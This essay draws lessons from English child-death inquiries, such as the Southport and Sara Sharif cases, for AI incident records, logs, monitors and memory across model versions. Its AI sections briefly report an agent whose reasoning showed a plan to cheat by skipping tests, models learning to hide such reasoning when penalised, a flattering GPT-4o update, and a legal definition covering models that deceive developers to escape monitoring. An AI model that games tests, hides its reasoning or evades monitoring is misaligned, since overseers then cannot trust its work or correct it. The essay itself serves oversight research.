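# Lessons from child-death inquiries for incident records and memory in AI oversight

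## How child deaths are reviewed, and what is recorded about AI systems in use

In England, when a child dies or suffers serious harm and the authorities know or suspect abuse or neglect, the agencies that dealt with the family review what they knew and what they did about it. They do this to learn how to protect other children better. Some cases have also led to an inquiry, a formal public investigation usually led by a judge or senior official. Inquiries have often found that several people each had a small worry about the child, but nobody put those worries together.

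Companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems also keep records. For a chatbot or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing the web or running code), these can show what users asked and what the system did. When something goes wrong, somebody has to check the records for earlier warning signs. The question is how much the people who do this work can learn from half a century of child-death reviews about what to record, how to carry a concern over when a new model replaces an old one, and when to pass it to someone with the power to act.

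### From public inquiries to serious case reviews

Accounts of child-death reviews usually start with Maria Colwell, a seven-year-old whose stepfather killed her in 1973. A public inquiry reported on her case the following year, and more inquiries came in the 1980s. Local agencies also held their own reviews, with little to guide them. In July 1988 the government made these reviews a regular procedure in the first edition of *Working Together*, its guidance to child protection agencies. The report of the Cleveland inquiry came out the same day, so agencies acting too late and agencies acting on too little evidence were both in the news when the system began. In Cleveland, in north-east England, doctors and social workers had separated many children from their parents on disputed diagnoses of sexual abuse. *Serious case reviews 1998 to 2019* (Dickens, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) traces how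 the review system developed after the 1988 guidance.

The new local reviews later became known as serious case reviews. The agencies had to hold one if a child had died and they knew or suspected that abuse or neglect was a factor. They could also hold one after serious harm, if there was cause for concern about how they had worked together. A local committee of the agencies commissioned the review. The 1988 guidance called for the facts, a judgement on whether decisions had been reasonable, a check on whether staff had followed procedure, a view on whether the services had matched the family's needs given the resources available, and recommendations. All this was expected to take two or three weeks. A 1999 revision narrowed the purpose to lessons about how agencies work together.

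Agencies had to send their reports to the Department of Health, but for years nobody kept a central record of how many reviews took place or what they found. The first of the regular national overviews, for 1998 to 2001, had to estimate the number of reviews, at about 90 a year across England and Wales, and used a sample of 40. The seven overviews that started with the 2003-05 cases hold data on more than 1,700 cases. Agencies had to publish a summary of each review from 1999 and, unless there was good reason not to, the full anonymised report from 2010. The children's charity NSPCC opened an online collection of reviews in 2013.

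Critics complained that serious case reviews were long and slow, and described what had happened without explaining why. In 2016 the government-commissioned Wood review called them a "discredited model". A new system replaced them over 2018 and 2019, and no agency could start a serious case review after September 2019.

### What happens after a death now

In each area, three "safeguarding partners" share responsibility for child protection: the local authority, the police, and the integrated care board, which plans local health services. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, an independent national body, sits above them, and its members come from social care, policing, health, education and charities. The panel's *Guidance for Safeguarding Partners* (2025) sets out the steps for a review.

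If the local authority knows or suspects that a child has been abused or neglected, it must notify the Panel when the child dies or suffers serious harm in its area. It has five working days from learning of the incident to do so. The partners then have 15 working days to complete a rapid review, in which they gather the facts, check whether any child needs immediate protection, and decide whether a longer review would teach them anything more. A senior delegate from each of the three partners signs off the rapid review.

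If they do want to look further, they commission a local child safeguarding practice review and appoint a reviewer. The reviewer needs relevant professional knowledge and no conflict of interest, and must be able to see events as the people involved saw them at the time "rather than using hindsight", which is hard for anyone who knows the outcome. Cases that are complex or of national importance can have a national review, which only the Panel can decide to hold, according to the Department for Education's *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026).

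The longer reviews take far more than the two or three weeks the government had in mind in 1988. Research in Practice's *Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel Learning Support and Capability Project* (2025) cites an analysis in which the median local review took 58 weeks after the rapid review, and the slowest took more than two and a half years. Most incidents never get a local review. In the year to March 2024, the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel received 330 notifications and 82 local reviews, though given these delays, many of the 82 must have concerned incidents from earlier years.

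The Department for Education's *Serious incident notifications* counts 357 notifications in the year to March 2026, about one for every 34,000 children. Of these, 160 concerned deaths. In 34 of the deaths, the child was in care and nobody knew of or suspected abuse or neglect; these are included because local authorities must report every death of a child in care. The department admits that some incidents go unreported, and it has proposed to stop publishing the series, partly for that reason. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel has begun its own quarterly counts. Its *Q4 rapid review analysis* covers 60 rapid reviews for incidents between January and March 2026, half of them about deaths.

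In the UK government's *Establishing a Child Protection Authority in England* (2026), ministers say they will dissolve the Panel once Parliament has legislated for a new authority and the authority is fully running.

### Who holds records on a child

Records about a child are split among several agencies, with no single file. The school knows about absences and whether the parents have withdrawn the child for home schooling. The family doctor knows about appointments, including missed ones, and may know about a parent's mental health. A health visitor, a nurse who sees families with children below school age, has notes on the baby's growth and perhaps on the state of the home. The police have a record of each call to the address. Children's social care, the local authority's social work service, has referrals (concerns formally passed on by other agencies), its own assessments, and any plan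 it made for the child.

The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Safeguarding children who are not in school* (2026) illustrates how slight each sign can be. It asks schools to act on low attendance, health staff to record missed health checks, and police officers at a domestic incident to ask whether there are children and where they go to school. Most of what these people write down is a concern, meaning a recorded observation that something may be wrong but that is too weak by itself to justify action. Many other organisations may record concerns too, as the Department for Education's *Working together to safeguard children* is also addressed to housing and probation services, immigration enforcement, the armed services and sports clubs.

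A local review joins the agencies' records into one chronology, but only after the harm. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel observes that most partners look back no more than 24 months, except where the child was very young or the incident happened earlier. The partners can choose a longer period if the history seems relevant. If they do not, the review may miss a concern from four years before, as the original decisions did.

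### Logs, monitors and model versions

The basic record of an AI system in use is its log, which stores what the system received, produced and did, with times and the model version. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), an agent's log can hold the user's request, the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction, placed before every conversation), and the agent's calls to tools such as a browser or a bank account, with the results. It may also hold a chain of thought, the working-out that many models write before they answer. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But the researchers who ran that evaluation also found that when developers penalise a model for such thoughts, it can learn to hide the behaviour, so a chain of thought that shows no cheating is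 only weak evidence that there was none.

The log records what the system did. An investigator also needs to know which safeguards the organisation had documented, what it changed after release and who approved the change. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Similarly, a reviewer in child protection wants the social worker's supervision notes as well as the visit notes.

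A monitor is a person or program that reads an AI system's activity and flags what looks wrong. Large providers use several programs in layers. Fast filters and classifiers check inputs and outputs during the conversation, and slower programs that use more computing power recheck whatever those flag. Other programs periodically go through logs in bulk, which offers the best chance of finding a pattern spread over many conversations. People sort the alerts, which can be numerous, and catch problems the programs miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

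A model version is one released state of a model, which a later version replaces. Large developers typically release new versions several times a year, so a version may be in wide use for only some months. Behaviour can also change while the name stays the same. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination. The next month, an edit to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A later reader could not tell from a log that gives only the product's name whether an event happened before or after such a change.

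### What counts as an AI incident

There is no agreed definition. Sidhu and colleagues compare several, and the main disagreement is over harm that nearly happened.

| Source of the definition | What counts | Does it cover harm that did not happen? | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public collection | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Yes | None |
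| OECD, an intergovernmental body | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No; a separate term, "AI hazard", covers it | None |
| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | No | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
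| California's SB 53 ("critical safety incident") | Four kinds of event with the most advanced models, including loss of control that causes death or injury | In part: it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. For the comparison with children, it is more useful to define an AI incident broadly, as an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or could have. Even this definition leaves out most of what would correspond to a teacher's note about a tired child. An odd answer that harmed nobody, or a tool call that a user found strange and cancelled, is a concern but not yet an incident. Aviation and some other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but according to Sidhu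 and colleagues, no system for doing so with AI is in wide use.

A model's developer usually has access to the most records. A company that deploys the model in its own product can see its customers' interactions, but perhaps not the model's chain of thought or changes to its training. A regulator sees what companies must report by law and whatever else it can demand afterwards. Public databases depend on news stories and voluntary submissions, which seldom include material as sensitive as a chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep such material and show it to investigators on request. People disagree about how long to keep it, since it contains so much private information about users.

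### Oversight memory, and the limits of the analogy

Both fields have a problem with memory, meaning what a later reviewer, human or AI, can and does retrieve about earlier concerns. A reviewer can't retrieve a record if someone has deleted it, if another organisation holds it and won't share it, or if nothing in it shows that it concerns the same child or the same model. Even when a record is available, reviewers may not open it. A full archive helps make records available, but it may do nothing to get them read.

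Organisations also lose memory in more ordinary ways. Olive Stevenson, in a minority report to the Colwell inquiry, warned in 1974 that children could be missed while agencies reorganised. Dickens and colleagues add that reorganisation breaks up teams and drives out staff, who take their knowledge with them. AI engineers use "memory" to mean something else, the store of notes that an agent carries from one session to the next to help it complete its tasks. Sidhu and colleagues doubt that such stores are good enough for an investigator who wants to trace what happened.

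Child protection records mostly concern a person who may suffer harm, whereas AI records concern a system or a user that may do harm. This is the main difference between the two fields, and it changes the consequences of a mistake. A false alarm about a child hurts the family that the service exists to help, and at worst it takes the child from a good home. A false alarm about a model may cost the developer some money and inconvenience its customers while engineers restrict and investigate the model. A false alarm about a user, however, affects a person, which makes it more like a false alarm about a family.

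A child is also one person with one history, however poor the records, whereas an AI model runs as many copies at once, for different companies, until its successor replaces it. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether the same fault in forty deployments counts as one incident or forty. It is also unclear whether a concern about one version should count against the next. Child protection methods therefore cannot simply be applied to AI. They can suggest which failures to look for and which remedies to try, but evidence from AI systems has to show whether those remedies work there.

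An AI investigator can sometimes rerun the system after an incident, which a child-death reviewer cannot do with a family. If the investigator still has the right model version and a full log, they can give the system the same inputs and watch what it does, perhaps many times, since the answers may vary.

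## Single inquiries: how known concerns stayed apart

Since nobody can rerun a family's history, a reviewer has to work out from files and interviews who knew what at each date. Four English cases, two from the 1970s and two from the 2020s, show five ways in which people can hold the pieces of a warning and still not act on it:

- Information never shared: the person who has it doesn't pass it on, often because nobody asks.
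- Information shared but not read: it reaches the right office and stays in a file.
- Information distorted in passing: the message arrives with a detail wrong, or without the detail that mattered.
- Information that faded over time: it is still in the old records, but later assessments leave it out or play it down.
- Information owned by nobody: several people know of the danger, and each thinks someone else is dealing with it. What is missing is risk ownership, meaning one named person or body responsible for assessing the risk and acting on it.

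A remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. For instance, a duty to share information does not help if the recipient never opens the file.

### Stephen Meurs and Darryn Clarke

Stephen Meurs died of malnutrition, and the report on his case came out in 1975. The family doctor knew that Stephen's mother was seriously depressed. The health visitor knew that the mother would not let her see Stephen, although the other children looked all right. The social worker knew that Stephen's grandfather and a neighbour had complained about his care. *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work* (Munro, 1999), a study of 45 British inquiry reports from 1973 to 1994, reports that nobody put these facts together until Stephen was dead.

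Each fact has an innocent explanation. Many depressed parents look after their children well, a child may be asleep when the health visitor calls, and neighbours sometimes exaggerate. But together the facts show that the health visitor had been unable to see a small boy whose mother might not be coping and whose grandfather thought he was badly looked after.

The social workers also mistakenly believed that the health visitor had seen Stephen alive and well. She had called at the home but seen only his siblings. Her visit therefore reassured them when it should have worried them. Comparing notes with her would have corrected the mistake and given them a third reason to worry. Munro thinks that accurate information might have led them to try harder to see Stephen, whose condition would have been obvious at once.

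In the case of Darryn Clarke, the subject of a 1979 government report, people passed the warning on, but it changed along the way. Darryn's relatives went to the police because they could find neither the boy nor his mother and feared that her boyfriend might injure him. After the message had gone through a long chain of people, the duty senior social worker heard that a little girl, living with her mother at a particular address, was in danger of neglect.

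The social worker went to the address and found nobody in. As the case did not sound urgent, he did nothing more until the relatives raised the alarm again. The message that reached him no longer mentioned the boyfriend or the violence, and an address had been added, which hid the fact that the child was missing. Each person in the chain may have made no more than a small mistake. An empty house would have alarmed someone who knew that the relatives couldn't find Darryn, but the social worker thought it only meant that the family was out.

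### Southport: five years of referrals

After the early inquiries, agencies adopted formal procedures for sharing what they knew. Staff in Lancashire used such procedures many times to share information about one teenager. On 29 July 2024, when he was 17, he murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England, and attacked other children and adults. The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), by its chair Sir Adrian Fulford, calls him only AR, to protect the survivors.

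In Lancashire, people with a concern about a child send it to a safeguarding hub, a joint office that decides which service should take the case. Children's social care takes the serious cases. An early-help team, which can only work with families that consent, takes many of the others. Moving a case from social care to early help is called "stepping it down". Prevent is a national programme to stop people from becoming involved in terrorism. Its police officers assess each referral and can send it to a Channel panel, where several agencies plan together.

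| Date | What happened | What the agencies did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | AR, aged 13, told the helpline Childline that he wanted to kill a pupil. He told police he had taken a knife to school about ten times | His school expelled him. The hub passed the case to early help. The child mental health service closed the school's referral after two days |
| 5 December 2019 | The Acorns School, which takes excluded pupils, made the first Prevent referral, over the knife, violent web searches and worsening behaviour | Prevent closed it on 31 January 2020 |
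| 11 December 2019 | AR went to his old school with a knife to attack the pupil, and hit another boy with a hockey stick | A court put him under the youth justice service for ten months. Social care assessed him, then stepped the case down in March 2020 |
| January 2021 | AR assaulted his father | Two council services recorded it but did nothing about AR's violence |
| 1 February 2021 | Second Prevent referral, over Instagram posts praising Colonel Gaddafi's regime | Prevent closed it after two weeks |
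| 22 April 2021 | Third Prevent referral, after AR looked at material about an attack at London Bridge | Prevent closed it after two weeks |
| September 2021 | Social care finished an assessment of his needs | It stepped the case down again |
| November 2021 | His parents rang 999 twice about his behaviour at home | Police sent the hub two referrals |
| 14 March 2022 | AR seemed calmer and was about to change schools | Early help closed the case |
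| 17 March 2022 | Police found AR on a bus with a knife | They took him home |
| September 2023 to July 2024 | AR refused almost all contact | Early help, which had reopened the case, closed it again. The mental health service closed its own on 23 July 2024, six days before the murders |

### A concern with no "destination"

The Southport Inquiry found that concerns raised about the harm AR might do to others "lacked an appropriate 'destination'". No person or agency was clearly responsible for making sure someone quickly assessed the danger to the public and did what they could to remove it. When the inquiry asked witnesses who had been responsible for AR's risk, it got no consistent answer.

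The agencies had three arrangements for working together, but none was designed for such a case. Prevent dealt with terrorism, child protection with harm to the child, and early help with support for the family. In early 2020 the case went through all of them. Prevent's officer closed the first referral because she saw no terrorist concern and believed that other agencies were already supporting AR. Social care's assessment dealt mainly with risks to AR, and his case was moved down to early help. In January the forensic mental health service, which specialises in dangerous behaviour, held a meeting to discuss who should carry out a risk assessment. The meeting named no lead agency, and someone remarked that the school had been left "holding the baby!". The service closed the case in March, saying it could add nothing until AR had an autism diagnosis, which he did not get until the end of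 the year.

The police repeatedly thought their work was done once they had sent a referral to the hub, and they did not routinely hear what happened to it. Only the youth justice service accepted that it had been responsible for assessing AR's risk to others, and then only for the length of the court order. It rated the risk "medium", apparently without knowing that he had said he meant to use the knives.

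This was only partly a gap between remits. Fulford thinks Prevent should have sent AR to a Channel panel all three times, given what its officers ought to have known. He also found that staff had acted in good faith and that a few were outstandingly good. But their referrals, assessments and case closures could look like activity on the case while no one answered the main question.

Fulford's first recommendation is that the inquiry's second phase consider which single agency or structure should record and monitor such children and coordinate the work with them. His second is that all the services share a risk assessment. He doubts that one system could ever be open to them all. The second phase has not settled the matter. In October 2026 the inquiry heard that councils need guidance on people prone to violence, so that they don't have to decide whether someone is a potential terrorist (Merrick,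 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*).

### What the agencies did with their records

Some of the information about AR never left The Acorns School. The school had a record of his web browsing on its computers for one day, 15 November 2019, which showed that he had looked up a school shooting and pictures of gruesome injuries. AR said that he looked at the same things as other pupils or followed links they had sent him. According to the Southport Inquiry, the record would have proved that he was lying. Prevent's officers did not press the school for it, and no police force saw it before the murders. In January 2022 the school recorded AR's remarks that violence is sometimes necessary and discussed them, but did not pass them to Prevent.

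Other information arrived but went unread. When AR moved to Presfield High School in March 2022, The Acorns School sent over its full safeguarding record. Nobody at Presfield opened it until after the murders, more than two years later. In May 2022, with the record unopened on its own system, Presfield asked the council's hub about AR's earlier contact with social services. The hub refused to share this without a parent's consent or an immediate safeguarding risk.

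Knowledge of what AR had done in 2019 also faded inside agencies. The youth justice service lowered its rating from medium to low in December 2020. The mental health service gave him four case managers in under three years, and the psychiatrist who took over in July 2022 did not know most of his history of violence. In June 2023 the last case manager wrote in a care plan that AR had come to the service partly because of "bringing knife to school and attacking peers". Eight months later she reviewed his risk form, where the entry for risks to others was "none". She had recorded the old facts herself but no longer gave them much weight.

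Fulford saw no sign that AR became less dangerous over these years. Staff had fewer chances to observe him because he rarely went to school and refused most appointments. At home, he was buying weapons. Before staff treat a lack of new incidents as good news, they need to ask whether anyone was in a position to notice one.

### The bus, 17 March 2022

AR was due to visit Presfield that day but went missing with a kitchen knife. His father called the police, who found him on a bus. AR told the officers that he had meant to stab someone to get his social media profiles deleted. He also mentioned making poison. No agency knew that two months earlier he had ordered chemistry equipment and castor beans, the raw material of the poison ricin.

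Two probationary constables who knew very little about AR's past handled the incident. The police opened a criminal investigation over the knife but soon closed it, putting the episode down to his mental health. The Southport Inquiry found that this was part of a pattern in which staff in several agencies used AR's autism to excuse his behaviour, although in his case it increased the risk. Fulford is clear that autism in general has no such link with violence.

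Most of the people who heard about the incident afterwards got a less serious account of it. AR's mental health case manager saw him the next day; he did not mention the knife, and she recorded no change in his risk. One of the constables sent the hub a high-risk referral, which the hub closed after failing to reach AR's mother. A council worker who interviews children who have gone missing had few details, and AR led her to believe that he had not carried a weapon. By April his psychiatrist knew about the knife, but nobody had told her that he had wanted to stab someone or had talked about poison. As with Darryn Clarke, the missing details were the ones that would have made the case urgent.

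The inquiry considers this day the clearest example of what poor information sharing led to. It concludes that if the agencies had known AR's history even moderately well, the police would have arrested him and probably searched his home, where they would have found the castor beans and a terrorist training manual he had downloaded.

### Why Southport is the closer parallel to AI

Most child-death inquiries are about a child whom adults harmed or neglected at home. AR was a child who killed other children, so his records, like an AI system's, described a possible source of harm. No one kept a file on his victims, and protecting them required someone to assess him, because watching over them more closely could not have done so.

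The services around AR used forms and meetings designed to identify risks to him, which were poorly suited to handling evidence of the risk he posed to others. Something similar could happen at an AI company if a report of dangerous behaviour went to a team that handles software faults, and the team closed it because the software was working as designed. The Southport case does not show whether this happens at AI companies.

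The parallel with AI is closer for users than for models. AR had a right to privacy, and AR's father obstructed the agencies. In November 2020 he refused to let early help share its assessment with the youth justice service. An AI company that worries about a user faces some of the same difficulties over consent, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to test its own model.

### Sara Sharif: a long history and no time to read it

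Sara Sharif's father and stepmother murdered her in Surrey in August 2023, when she was ten. Two independent reviewers heard from more than 40 practitioners for the local review, which was published in November 2025. The Transparency Project's *Sara Sharif what we now know from the safeguarding review* sets out the review's findings. Surrey's children's services had dealt with the family since before Sara's birth. The council twice went to court over the children's care and then settled for a supervision order, under which Sara stayed with her family.

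In 2019 the family court had to decide which parent Sara should live with. An inexperienced social worker left critical information about the council's long involvement out of a report for the judge, according to BBC News' *Council visited wrong home before Sara Sharif's murder*. Sara went to live with her father and stepmother. Her father had a history of domestic abuse, but professionals had lost sight of how serious and repeated it was after the second set of care proceedings ended in 2015. He had been on a course for abusers. Staff took his word that he had completed it, and nobody had set out how to judge whether he had changed.

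In March 2023 Sara's school reported three bruises on her face, one of them the size of a golf ball. The council had 24 hours to decide what to do. It had many files on the family, but the reviewers found that "there was no time to explore this in depth". Staff did not ask the police, who knew about the father's violence, and did not go back to the school, which had seen a bubbly girl become quiet. They spoke to the father, who lied about the marks, and then took no further action.

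No single agency had the complete picture, as the safeguarding consultant Eyers writes in *Sara Sharif*, but the council had much of it. Its staff needed one phone call to the police and enough time to read the records the council already held. They could have decided to take longer, and the reviewers criticise them for relying on the father's account instead. If other agencies had only sent more documents, the same staff would have had more to read in the same 24 hours.

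Sara's father took her out of school the following month. The school gave the council the family's new address, but nobody updated the system. On 7 August 2023 council staff went to the old address to check on her. They discovered the mistake back at the office and put off another visit until September. Her father and stepmother killed her the day after the failed visit, BBC News reports. The inquest may still correct parts of this account. In September 2026 the coroner refused anonymity to three council staff (Marinko, 2026, *Coroner rejects anonymity request ahead of 10-year-old's murder inquest*).

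### What one case can establish

A good case report is strong evidence of how a failure happened. The Southport Inquiry had the documents and could question the people who wrote them, so there is little doubt that one school sent a file and another left it unopened. This shows that a system for passing on concerns needs to check separately that a file was delivered and that someone read it.

An inquiry can't show how often schools leave such files unopened, because nobody investigates the unread file of a pupil who never hurts anyone. Munro accepts that inquiries are a biased sample but still thinks they are representative, since professionals who read them generally find them typical and studies of everyday casework have found similar habits. I find no reason in the cases to doubt this. But if the same failures are common where no child dies, they can't by themselves explain why a child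 died here.

A single case is even weaker evidence about what would have prevented the deaths. Fulford thinks it "highly likely" that the murders would not have happened if suitable arrangements had been in place from December 2019. He is even more certain that they would not have happened if AR's parents had reported what they learned in the last week. His argument about the bus is plausible, because there were castor beans to find. But police had already arrested AR once, in December 2019. They took devices from his home, searched them with very few terms and reported nothing significant, and his risk rating went down during the court order that followed. A second arrest might have gone better, but Fulford had to guess what the courts and agencies would then have done over the next two years, and he already knew about the murders when he made that guess.

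## Analyses of many reviews: what recurs and how often

An inquiry can show that one school left a pupil's file unopened, but finding out how often inquiries report such failures requires reading many reports and counting. Munro did this for public inquiries, and several research teams later did it for serious case reviews. Almost all the cases ended in death or serious harm, so the counts have the same bias as the single inquiries.

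### What 45 inquiry reports criticised

Munro studied every available report of a British child abuse inquiry from 1973 to 1994, except one for which only the conclusions were public. She sorted each criticism of the professionals by type of error and counted them. The reports ranged from pamphlets to substantial books. The shorter ones may have left out failings that a longer report would discuss, so a failing may have occurred in more cases than she counted.

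| What the inquiry concluded | Share of the 45 reports |
|---|---|
| Staff did not recognise the significance of known risk factors | 55% |
| An undetected error in communication had serious consequences | 40% |
| Staff did not use the family's past history | 36% |
| Sharing all the information might have led to a more accurate view of the risk | 27% |
| Staff missed a pattern of increasing risk | 22% |
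| Social workers did not look at their own files | 18% |
| Nobody deserved criticism | 25% |

In a quarter of the reports, the inquiry thought nobody could have predicted the death, given what people then knew about child abuse. In 42% of the reports, inquiries cleared or praised the social workers, whom the press usually blamed.

The most persistent criticism was that professionals were slow to change their minds. In 14 of the cases, they looked into an allegation of abuse, decided there was little or no risk, and then investigated later allegations poorly. Leanne White's social worker, for example, found no grounds for concern after a first report and then ignored reports from two other sets of neighbours. The inquiries criticised staff in these cases for not revisiting the first assessment, but seldom faulted the assessment itself.

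Who raised the concern also mattered. In 31 cases staff substantially revised their view of the risk at some point, most often because a professional had reported a serious injury. Neighbours and relatives also reported many injuries, but with little effect. Members of the public had made referrals in ten of the 14 cases where staff saw little risk. In the 12 cases where staff saw a significant risk and monitored the family, every referral came from a professional. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since a doctor can often say what caused an injury and a neighbour usually can't. An AI developer that receives reports from both its own testers and the public could check whether it makes the same distinction, and whether the quality of the reports justifies it.

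Social workers treated children's own accounts in a similar way. Ten reports discussed what a child had told social workers. Seven children denied abuse or backed up their parents' story, and the social workers believed all seven, although the inquiries later decided that six of them had not told the truth. Three children truthfully said that someone was abusing them, and the social workers did not believe them. Staff were mostly sceptical of evidence that conflicted with what they already thought.

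Munro explains these errors with psychological research on memory and judgement. People tend to use the facts that come to mind most easily, which are the vivid, concrete and emotional ones, and those they heard first or last. A conversation with a mother this morning is easier to remember than a four-year-old letter in a thick file. The explanation fits the pattern well, but counting criticisms in reports cannot test it. Munro also cites Farmer and Owen, who studied 120 case conferences (the meetings where agencies plan for a child) and found that later meetings usually endorsed the first assessment even when it was deficient.

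### Sharing improved, but use did not

Most of the 12 reports that blamed unshared knowledge date from before 1979. The early inquiries blamed procedure because professionals had no formal way to pool what they knew. Agencies then introduced procedures and training for sharing information, and this criticism became less common. Munro thinks the decline may show that the inquiries' recommendations worked. But criticism of staff for basing assessments on too narrow a range of evidence did not fall in the same way, and more of the information was reaching people who then did not use it.

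The four critical reports on the 12 monitored families show the same change on a very small scale. The two earlier reports blamed poor communication between professions, and the two later ones blamed poor assessment of information the professionals had shared.

This is Munro's most useful result, but it measures what inquiries complained about, which may differ from what staff did. A panel in 1975 would have noticed missing procedures first because so many were missing, and may have looked less hard at how people used what they had. Still, some cases leave little doubt. The people at a case conference on Stephanie Fox had read a paediatrician's report that some of her injuries were not accidental, yet they concluded that there was no evidence of non-accidental injury. A better procedure for sharing the report would have made no difference, because they already had it.

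*Pathways to harm, pathways to protection* (Sidebotham, Brandon and colleagues, 2016) covered the serious case reviews of 2011 to 2014 and examined 66 of the reports in depth. Information sharing came up as an issue in 65 of them. This does not contradict Munro, who counted only the 12 inquiries which concluded that sharing everything might have led to a better assessment. The 65 range from reports of direct failures to protect a child to reviews that only listed sharing as something to improve. Because nearly every report meets this broader test, the count is little help in identifying what caused the harm.

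### Cleveland and Orkney

Two of the 45 inquiries, those into Cleveland and the Scottish islands of Orkney, concerned too much intervention. In Orkney, social workers removed a large number of children in 1991 because, as in Cleveland, they suspected sexual abuse. No child died, and even with hindsight it is unclear how many had suffered abuse. Both inquiries severely criticised the professionals for being overconfident in their first assessments and not reviewing them critically.

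So professionals who held on to a first judgement could harm children whether they had judged the family safe or abusive. Training staff to be more suspicious would make some of these errors rarer and others more common. Munro suggests that workers should instead argue the opposite of what they believe. Someone who thinks a family is safe would argue that the children are at risk, and someone convinced of abuse would do the reverse. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that this was the most effective way to reduce overconfidence, but their research was a psychology study, not a study of social work. Munro doubts that a case conference is the right place for it, because groups tend towards agreement, and prefers one-to-one supervision.

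The sample has two reports of this kind and 43 others, but it can't show which error is more common, because a child's death is far more likely to lead to an inquiry than a needless removal is.

The same gap affects a claim by Sidebotham and colleagues that in over ten years of analysing reviews they never found a child who came to harm because a professional had shared information. Agencies hold these reviews when they suspect that abuse or neglect played a part in a death or serious injury, so a family whose children were removed because of a false rumour would not normally appear in them.

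### Start again syndrome

*Analysing child deaths and serious injury through abuse and neglect* (Brandon, Belderson and colleagues, 2008), one of the periodic overviews of serious case reviews, studied 161 reviews from 2003 to 2005, 47 of them in detail. Many of the families where children suffered severe neglect had been known to social care for years, and some for generations. Their long, confusing histories left workers feeling helpless. Workers commonly coped by putting the history aside and concentrating on the present, which the researchers called "start again syndrome".

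When deciding whether a mother could look after her next child, agencies helped her make a fresh start without first working out what had gone wrong before and whether it had changed. This was most dangerous where social services had already removed children from the family because of neglect. Agencies often meant it kindly, and a parent who has changed deserves to have that recognised, but without the history staff could not tell whether she had changed.

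The agencies' habits made it easier to forget what they knew about a family. They kept changing the family's worker, closed cases, lost files, referred families elsewhere, and began court proceedings and then dropped them. They also reassessed families repeatedly, which can feel thorough but makes the previous assessment easier to overlook. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be testing a new model version without looking at what people had reported about the old one.

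A family's move to another area has much the same effect. Dickens, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Learning for the future*, analysed the last serious case reviews, from 2017 to 2019, and warn that the receiving council may treat the family as a new case. In one review, the old council transferred the case electronically, the new council did not pick it up, and there was no mechanism to alert the old one. The reviewer proposed an automatic confirmation of receipt. Dickens and colleagues would add a conversation between the two teams, because a worker new to a file may not see what matters in it. Both proposals are sensible, but neither was tested in the reviews.

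Services had also stopped attending to many of the children before they came to harm. In the 2011 to 2014 reviews, only 12% had a current child protection plan, the formal plan for a child at risk of significant harm. Almost two-thirds had at some time been involved with social care at least as a "child in need", the level below. Sidebotham and colleagues think, with hindsight, that services closed many of these cases too soon or gave the families too little continuing support.

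### Concerns that went in and stayed there

Children's social care often treated incoming information either as a formal referral, to which staff had to respond, or as "information only", which they logged without acting on it. In one case Sidebotham and colleagues describe, a hospital midwife had considerable concerns after a baby's birth and wanted to make a referral. A social worker discussed them with her in detail, advised her not to refer formally and told her that the information would be kept on record for future reference. Because there was no referral, procedure did not require anyone to respond, and her concerns had no effect even though she had shared them, as reviews constantly recommend.

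In other cases the recipients read the information but did not understand it. One young person who had been under mental health services for several years badly injured a younger child. Other professionals knew he had been diagnosed with conduct disorder, but the mental health staff had not explained what this meant for his behaviour or for the safety of others. Over time the other professionals became less worried. Dickens and colleagues conclude that specialists need to "translate" what they know, ideally in a conversation where the other person can ask questions. Heavy workloads had made such conversations rarer.

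Computer systems helped less than people hoped. The overviews repeatedly describe them as useful tools, but a message in a system can falsely reassure the sender that someone has received and understood it. Brandon and colleagues found some evidence that speaking directly to a colleague was a quicker and more effective way to share a concern.

### Disagreements that nobody settled

Sometimes two agencies had the same facts and drew different conclusions. Brandon and colleagues found that staff hesitated to challenge another professional, apparently because they lacked confidence, knowledge, experience or status. Staff rarely pursued differences of opinion "to a satisfactory conclusion". About fifteen years later, Dickens and colleagues again found frequent unresolved disagreement, especially over how serious a risk was and whether it justified social care involvement.

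Schools had particular trouble getting social care involved. In one case, teachers who tried to escalate their concerns about a child were told that the next multi-agency meeting would discuss them, but later meetings were cancelled or went ahead without anyone from social care. Another school excluded a pupil to force social care to act. Social care staff complained that schools often asked for their help without saying what support they wanted, when a psychologist or behaviour specialist might have been more suitable. Both complaints may have been fair, but the child had to wait while the two sides disagreed.

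Rank also affected whether professionals challenged decisions. One child was on a high dose of an addictive medicine for an unusually long time. The family doctor and the pharmacist both had doubts, but a specialist paediatrician had prescribed it and the doctors in the practice felt bound to continue. In another case, a family doctor asked for a review after social care declined to authorise a medical examination for suspected sexual abuse. Managers and other professionals discussed the request informally and upheld the decision, but did not record why or tell the doctor the outcome.

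Staff also kept quiet out of sympathy. They knew how stretched the other agency was, so they did not challenge decisions they thought were unsafe, or did not make referrals they expected it to refuse. This is hard to see from outside, because a referral that nobody makes leaves no record of a disagreement.

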